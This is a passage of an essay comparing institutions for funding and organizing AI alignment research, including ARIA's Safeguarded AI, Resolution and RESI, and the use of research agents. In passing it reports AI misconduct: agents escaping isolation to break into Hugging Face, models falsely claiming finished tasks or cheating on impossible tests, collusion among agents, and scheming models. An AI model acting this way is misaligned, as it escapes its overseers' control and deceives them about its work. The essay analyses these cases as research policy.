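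To apply this to a power grid, engineers and AI systems would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI system would then search for a proof that a new automatic controller respects the limit under all the conditions the model allows, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Finding the proof may be extremely hard, but checking it is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. People still have to trust the model of the grid, because the proof does not cover anything the model leaves out.

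Dalrymple planned to fund theory and software tools, give a single nonprofit £18 million for machine learning, and pay teams to try the method on real problems. He wanted the program to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow area where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He looked for areas that scientists already understood and could measure. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules also favor such problems, but success on them would not show that the method works on poorly understood ones.

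His larger hope was that a successful program would persuade rival AI developers to cooperate on this route. Using a simple game-theoretic model, he estimated that they would have reason to do so if they believed it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He guessed that people currently expected about 30 years and 3 percent, and hoped the program would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent.

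In late 2025 Dalrymple canceled the machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so a special team would mostly build abilities those models would gain anyway. When he told colleagues he would probably select nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call. ARIA moved the £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to the tools. His forecast looks right so far, since general-purpose systems have become very good at writing computer-checked proofs.

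Supporters of the ARPA model value this freedom to change course. But ARIA canceled the award after offering to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for it. If ARIA did this often, strong teams might stop applying.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before its launch, replaced Dalrymple in 2026, and he became an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program, which ends in 2027, now aims to let AI agents produce software and other designs with mathematical guarantees.

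That is useful, but further from alignment. A proof that a piece of software is secure protects its users even if the AI system that wrote it had bad aims, but it does not improve those aims. Dalrymple mentioned faster feedback as one reason for choosing information technology, so this could be a mild case of research moving toward what people can demonstrate soon. But he also wanted to protect critical systems before AI made attacks on them easier, which is a good reason to hurry.

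The results ARIA highlights are still preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses. The cybersecurity projects will face a stricter test, because a separate team will attack each system the builders say they have verified. It may still be hard to say in 2027 whether the program as a whole succeeded, because as AI improves, Ammann intends to keep revising what counts as ambitious.

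### Grants for outside researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, chose a more conventional design for its Alignment Project. Researchers propose their own projects, outside experts review them, and AISI makes the awards. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a typical award is between £50,000 and £1 million, and the fund exceeds £27 million, though the project's former managers put it at £30 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and left the selection to AISI.

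OpenAI gives a good reason for paying outsiders, which is that the field will need ideas that don't depend on today's main methods if those methods stop working on more capable systems. The Alignment Project therefore supports research in subjects as varied as game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. £27 million would pay for 54 projects at £500,000 each, many more separate ideas than a single laboratory could pursue.

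The project resembles the NIH's calls for proposals, which mostly attracted scientists already working on related topics. AISI may do better, because a theorist who changes subject does not have to replace a laboratory. Expert review also removes weak proposals reasonably well, though it ranks strong ones poorly. The design's main weakness is that, after the awards, each grant holder works on her own question with a small budget, and nobody is in a position to combine two partly successful approaches, as Groves did with the uranium plants.

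The program also lost many of the people who knew it best. In June 2026 AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project announced they were starting Resolution, the nonprofit that wants more varied approaches. Existing grants can continue without them. Most ARPA-E projects changed directors at least once with no sign of harm, but an agency that replaces one director at a time keeps colleagues who remember why she chose a project. It is too early to judge the research, but a useful early measure would be how many grant holders from other fields still work on alignment two years after their grants end.

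### Resolution

Resolution wants its researchers in constant contact because its founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. In that time, separate organizations that exchange ideas every six months would manage only a few exchanges. One of the founders' examples is debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Game theorists might prove that honesty is the best strategy in debate, but the proof is no use if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy. Whether it does is a question for people who study how neural networks learn.

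The founders also want guarantees in advance, for example that a training method will make unsafe behavior acceptably rare given enough time and data. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks. Resolution's proofs will therefore rest on simplifying assumptions, and its experimenters will try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

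A few research directors will each control the direction, hiring and culture of one area, and report to Irving. The founders hope to employ 40 to 80 people by mid-2028. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has promised them $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Resolution says the decision took six weeks from the first conversation. DARPA usually takes longer to get from a call for proposals to a contract.

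The $52 million is conditional on growth rather than research results, so researchers don't have to produce a quick success, but the directors have a reason to hire fast. If each employee costs $600,000 a year including computing, a staff of 60 would spend the firm funding in three years and the full amount in about four and a half. The Howard Hughes scientists took four or five years to outperform their peers, so the firm funding might run out before the value of the research is clear.

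Resolution is structured like Bell Labs and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, which also put small groups with different skills close together. Hollingsworth's comparison of biomedical institutions supports that choice, although such places also attract able people, which may explain some of their success. Resolution also pursues several approaches in parallel, but Irving may find it harder than Oppenheimer did to move people between them. He has promised his directors substantial autonomy, and a director is unlikely to volunteer that her own area has failed.

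Resolution could weaken other groups too. Its founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce, that they will compete for them with other new organizations, and that they do not plan to train beginners. They intend to give some of their money to outside researchers, which would slightly offset this effect.

### A theory institute modeled on cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, puts even more weight on theory. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. RESI takes its model from the history of codes. For centuries people invented codes, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. In the 1970s and 1980s cryptographers began to define security exactly. One definition requires that an eavesdropper who sees a coded message cannot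 feasibly learn anything useful about its contents. They could then prove that a code met the definition, provided that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, was hard.

RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety. It would also count a proof that a goal is impossible as progress, because people would then know to restate the goal. The leaders of each working group will decide how it operates. When RESI described its plans, it had not settled the groups' topics or leaders, but it suggested topics such as how to delegate work to AI systems, how to design incentives for them, and what the law could contribute.

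Cryptography shows that theorists can turn a vague aim into a precise one, which alignment badly needs. But it is a single success picked in hindsight, and it was easier in one respect. Cryptographers know exactly what a code does because somebody wrote its rules, which is not true of a trained network. Theory can also take a long time to reach wide use. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, but most people first used it in web browsers in the 1990s. RESI expects AI tools to speed up its work and thinks partial results can help with current systems. Both are possible, but RESI has no results yet to support them.

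Among the older institutions, RESI looks most like the Rockefeller Institute, which was organized around individual scientists rather than departments. Goldwasser's record suggests that RESI will attract excellent people. If it succeeds, it will be hard to tell how much of their work they would have done at their universities anyway.

### AI Forge

The American government has chosen much shorter projects. AI Forge is a joint program of DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI systems. *AI Forge* (2026) lists challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attacks. One challenge is to develop tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in real use, since a capable agent may recognize today's tests. The partners drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and officials from more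 than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and they plan to update the list every six months. They chose problems that companies neglect for lack of immediate profit.

Universities do the research. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the program's website, describes how the agencies choose projects. Each university may submit one five-page proposal per round. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to present in person and then picks the winners. Each winner has 12 months and must demonstrate its results to the council at the end. First-round winners get up to $1.5 million each.

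Although DARPA is involved, a council makes the choices that DARPA normally leaves to a program manager, so the design is closer to the wartime research office than to the ARPA model. That office could mostly apply existing science, whereas the AI Forge list includes problems for which the basic science is missing, such as finding out which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions.

A year is very short for such a problem, and requiring a final demonstration encourages teams to choose work they can demonstrate. The agencies will also have revised their list twice by the time a project finishes. The limit of one proposal per university seems particularly unwise, because a university with ten strong teams has to choose among them before any outside expert has seen their ideas. Only citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and some alignment researchers refuse military money,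 which further shrinks the pool of applicants.

In August 2026 the program had 129 participating institutions. Its first round had closed to applicants, but no projects were active. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed a second list, whose nine challenges included how to control AI systems that do research themselves. A project that starts this winter would report results around the end of 2027.

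### Teams inside AI companies

Company teams can study the most capable models before anyone else and change how the company trains them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for example, its researchers could look for signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs such access or a lot of computing power, but grants that they have no advantage in many other kinds.

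Bell Labs is again the nearest precedent, since its researchers also worked on problems that arose in their employer's own system. But AT&T was a monopoly, whereas AI companies compete to release the next model. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its struggle for computing power within ten months. A company can also redirect a team without outside approval, which a university or an independent funder cannot do.

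The founders of Resolution decided against joining a company partly because they wanted to be free to warn the public if alignment turned out to be harder than the companies hoped. But they won't be fully independent. They expect companies to keep the strongest models to themselves for long periods and share them only with groups that have good security. An outside group that needs a company's permission to study its models may hesitate to criticize it.

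The table compares the six designs on the five choices that make up an institution's rules. Entries with "probably" are inferences from how each design is organized.

| | Who sets the problem | Who selects | How long funding lasts | How people judge progress | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Program director | Program director | Until the end of 2027 | Verified systems that withstand attack | Program director and ARIA's leaders |
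| Alignment Project | Researchers, within broad topics | AISI, after expert review | One grant at a time | Probably published research | Probably nobody until a grant ends |
| Resolution | Research directors | Research directors, who hire their own staff | No announced end date | Proofs and experiments | Probably Irving |
| RESI | Leaders of working groups | Probably the founders and group leaders | No fixed term for a project | Definitions, proofs and working examples | Probably the group leaders |
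| AI Forge | Government agencies, with advice from companies | Governing Council | 12 months | A demonstration to the council | Probably the agencies |
| Company teams | Company managers | Company managers | As long as the company wants | Usefulness for current models, and papers | Company executives |

Of the six, only Safeguarded AI has arranged for a separate team to try to break everything its researchers build. The others could copy this fairly cheaply. Resolution, for instance, could pay an outside group to look for training runs in which its assumptions fail.

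### Should there be one large project?

Resolution, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI have about $275 million between them. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's money, more than a hundred times as much. Some people think AI needs an effort on that scale, but they disagree about what that effort should do.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. Alignment would be at most one part of such a project. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues discussed an international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but solely for AI safety research. It would give researchers the computing power, engineers and access to advanced models that they cannot get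 on their own.

The best argument for a joint safety project is that researchers at rival companies cannot examine one another's unreleased models. A project with access to all of them could test whether a method that works on one company's models also works on the others'. It could afford experiments too expensive for a nonprofit, and its researchers would not have to help with the next product. If its leaders had authority like Groves's, they could also move people quickly when an approach failed.

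But the Manhattan Project had a goal that everyone could recognize, while alignment researchers do not agree on theirs. A large project would have to settle on a definition of success, and its size would make that definition hard to challenge. The managed search for cancer viruses, for example, was a well-funded program organized around a mistaken belief. Ho and colleagues also worried that a joint project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could influence real systems, and that companies might refuse to share their models.

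International projects can be very slow as well. In 2006, seven partners signed the agreement to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They hoped to switch it on in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034. CERN has a much better record, but its member countries were not competing to sell its discoveries.

A project that also built the most capable AI could put too much power in too few hands. Forethought, a research nonprofit, tentatively argued in 2024 against merging Western AI efforts into a single project, mainly for this reason. Such a project would not necessarily free alignment researchers from deadlines, since a government racing a foreign rival may be no more patient than a company.

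Nelson's advice for uncertain problems was to start several cheap efforts, then concentrate the money on those with the best early results. The present mixture of programs follows the first part of that advice quite well, but nobody is responsible for concentrating the money later. Suppose an experiment next year showed that debate fails whenever the AI systems are much more capable than the judge. Irving could move Resolution's researchers to other work, but grant holders and company teams could continue with debate as long as their own funders let them. Governments could address this without a new Manhattan Project, for example by paying for shared access to models and computing, and by asking one body to publish which approaches have failed.

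## Do these lessons hold when AI agents do much of the research?

Resolution, RESI and Safeguarded AI all expect AI systems to do part of their research. But the evidence on how to organize research comes from human researchers, who have careers to protect and rarely all make the same mistake. Research agents, AI systems that carry out research tasks with little human help, have no careers to protect and are more likely to all make the same mistake.

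### What research agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much work the company's researchers delegate to agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

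Choosing which experiment to run next requires more judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4.

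The models were weaker at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also supplies every problem, so it does not test whether a model can find one worth solving.

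Anthropic has tried using agents for alignment research. In April 2026, it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method from 0, if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, to 1, if the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on a production model.

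A second experiment held up better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison favored the agents somewhat, because the 28 human researchers had at most eight hours each. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that people already know how to measure.

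### What becomes cheap and what becomes scarce

Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents ease that shortage and make it much cheaper to pursue several approaches in parallel. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, so a funder could buy 32 Opus attempts for the price of one expert attempt.

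Those 32 attempts are useful only if they differ from one another. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. That still leaves roughly 200 distinct ideas, but a funder who counted attempts would greatly overestimate how many approaches she was trying.

Replication and experiments on the rules of research also become cheaper. Comparing two sets of rules by how often they produce breakthroughs would take about 4,600 projects, or nearly $14 billion at ARPA-E's prices. At TasteVal's $282 each, they would cost $1.3 million. TasteVal's problems are far smaller than an ARPA-E project and may never yield a breakthrough, but a funder could afford to compare many rules for agents, which would be too expensive to do for people.

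When AI agents run the experiments, choosing questions and judging results become the slow steps. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: two to choose the question, six to run experiments and two to decide what the results mean. Agents that run the experiments ten times faster would shorten the project to 4.6 weeks, and even instant experiments would shorten it only to four.

Producing results faster also gives reviewers more to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct, often by computer, but alignment researchers have no such procedure for checking a claim that a future model will be honest.

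Computing power becomes scarcer as agents use more of it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. At that rate, a nonprofit with 60 researchers would spend $36 million over 250 working days, a third of the money Resolution has firmly secured. Leike's team at OpenAI failed to get the computing power it sought when human researchers still did most of the work. A team in that position today would also lose much of its workforce, because agents need computing power to run.

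### A purpose instead of a goal

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages. Within days the agents had coordinators and had divided up the work. Asaria and colleagues infer that any large population of agents will organize itself, so people should design the organization first. They propose six principles, modeled largely on human science.

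1. Give agents a purpose, not a goal.
2. Build institutions instead of relying on instructions. In one set of simulated markets, enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50 to 5.6 percent of runs, while a written ban made no reliable difference.
3. Steer research by deciding which proposals receive resources, without assigning anyone a task.
4. Keep approaches diverse, partly by not sharing every result immediately.
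5. Make checking a job of its own, with credit for negative results.
6. Give researchers lasting identities and records that others can consult.

They use "goal" to mean an outcome, such as proving a certain theorem, and "purpose" to mean a practice, such as advancing a field. A negative result or a well-argued decision to stop can therefore also fulfill a purpose. They prefer purposes for two reasons. A capable agent tends to reach its goal at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out, and almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and remove constraints. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing test goals, some of which were impossible.

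To test the idea, Asaria and colleagues gave one group of agents a problem it was unlikely to solve. The Ramsey number R(5,5) is the smallest number of guests a party needs to guarantee that five of them all know one another or five are all strangers to one another. Mathematicians have narrowed down its value only with extensive computer searches, and the agents had to find tighter limits with proofs that a person could check by hand. The agents found no such proof and did not fabricate one. They reported the best limits they could verify and where each method got stuck.

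This is encouraging, but it involved only one group working on one problem, and nobody gave the same problem to agents with an ordinary goal. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. If giving agents a purpose halved that rate, about 120 runs under each kind of instruction would probably be enough to detect the difference. That comparison would cost only about $70,000 if each run cost as much as one in TasteVal.

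Asaria and colleagues have also built a working version, in which some ten thousand agents have done research. It is organized like a grant agency with peer review and no program manager. A few hundred "principal investigator" agents write proposals, three AI judges score them, and each winner directs about a hundred other agents. A human "mayor" writes the calls for proposals, chooses which labs receive them, shapes the judging and sets the total budget.

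The mayor asked only for better ways to train language models. The labs settled on growing a large model out of a small trained one, and one lab reported that this reached the same quality with about 30 percent less computing. Other labs that tested the claim disagree about whether it holds, and no outsider has reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a central planner, or with unorganized agents, on the same computing budget. They also chose a subject in which labs can measure quality precisely, so the result is weak evidence of how the design would do on alignment.

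Some familiar problems appeared in a new form during the deployment. Writing a proposal takes an agent almost no effort, so one small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred. In another case, an agent looked through the jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

### Goals for the population, freedom for the agents

Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that people should set collective research goals and assign resources to them, while agents choose their own hypotheses and methods. This is one of his seven principles. Funders usually judge a problem, a method and a team together because capable researchers are scarce. Törnberg thinks that if agents are plentiful, people could decide only which problems matter, then reward any independently confirmed progress.

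He warns that such rewards could lead agents to raise the measured result and neglect unexpected discoveries. This is the multitask problem again, and he cites Holmstrom and Milgrom for it. He proposes leaving room for open-ended exploration, revising the goals over time, and making sure that nobody's conclusions depend on what the funder hopes to hear.

The two proposals are more alike than their slogans suggest, since the mayor also sets a direction and leaves the methods open. They differ on when to pay. Törnberg would reward confirmed progress, as a prize does, whereas Asaria and colleagues pay before the work starts, so a lab loses no funding when its idea fails. Paying in advance looks safer for alignment, because when nobody can properly confirm progress, a reward for it becomes a reward for looking successful. Advance funding doesn't remove that pressure, though, since agents may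 learn to write proposals that the judges like.

Törnberg offers no results yet, and he runs the experimental journal for AI researchers that he uses as an example. He cautions that principles from human institutions may not work for agents. He wants to test them by running populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different rules.

### Can theory filter out false progress?

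Resolution is betting heavily on automation. Its founders argue that theory makes automation more trustworthy, because a proof and an experiment catch different mistakes.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 training methods, 20 of which make models safer. An experiment passes 90 percent of the good methods and 5 percent of the bad ones, so 18 good and 49 bad methods pass, and only 27 percent of those that pass are good. A theoretical check, whose mistakes are unrelated to the experiment's, then passes 80 percent of the remaining good methods and 20 percent of the remaining bad ones. That leaves about 14 good and 10 bad methods, so nearly 60 percent are good. If the second test were instead another experiment that made the same mistakes as the first, it would pass the same 67 methods, and the share of good ones would stay at 27 percent.

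The argument is sound if the theory applies to real systems. Resolution's proofs will rest on simplifying assumptions, so even a correct proof will need experimental support. The founders also doubt that automation will succeed in time, and two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write a detailed case against relying on it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a test on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but the paper gives several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to find.

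Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for hidden scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They can produce more work than anyone can read, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. AI agents then produce ten studies, each twice as likely to look reassuring if the model is safe as if it is scheming, and all ten look reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption that still has a 10 percent chance of being false, and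 that the studies provide no evidence if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent.

Most sciences eventually correct such errors because later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, that failure might be the release of a dangerous system. They see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready: training agents on easier tasks in the hope that their skill transfers, and dividing hard judgments into parts that people can check.

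Chen and colleagues reply that their experiment avoids the danger because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. This is a fair reply for the faults they studied, to the extent that the benchmarks measure them. The objection still applies to the rest of alignment research, including the choice of benchmarks. But it rests mostly on argument, because nobody has measured whether reviewers miss a larger share of agents' errors than of people's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers to see which errors reviewers find.

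### Which lessons carry over

Lessons that depend on careers transfer least well. If Howard Hughes appointments made biologists bolder, it was probably because they no longer feared losing their laboratories, a concern that doesn't apply to agents. DARPA loses knowledge when its managers leave, but this should be less of a problem with agents, which can leave complete records. But the people who direct the agents still have careers, so pressure on them for quick results can affect the research.

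The lessons about fixed targets may apply more strongly to AI agents. A scientist paid a flat salary usually cares about things her employer does not measure, but developers train agents largely by rewarding scores. An agent whose training rewarded finished results may treat every task as a milestone review, whatever purpose its instructions describe. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tests 45 percent of the time. Cheating seems to depend on the setting, because Jaffe and Sherburn found none in the final submissions of four newer models on problems designed to discourage it.

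Peer review may suffer most from the use of copies of one model. ARPA-E's directors paid attention when one reviewer loved a proposal that the others disliked, and reviews from three copies of the same model may seldom differ so usefully. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different model families and recording each opinion before they see one another's. That should help, but Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies also tend to respond similarly. Before relying on such a panel, a funder could test for this by planting errors in papers and counting how often two reviewers miss the same one.
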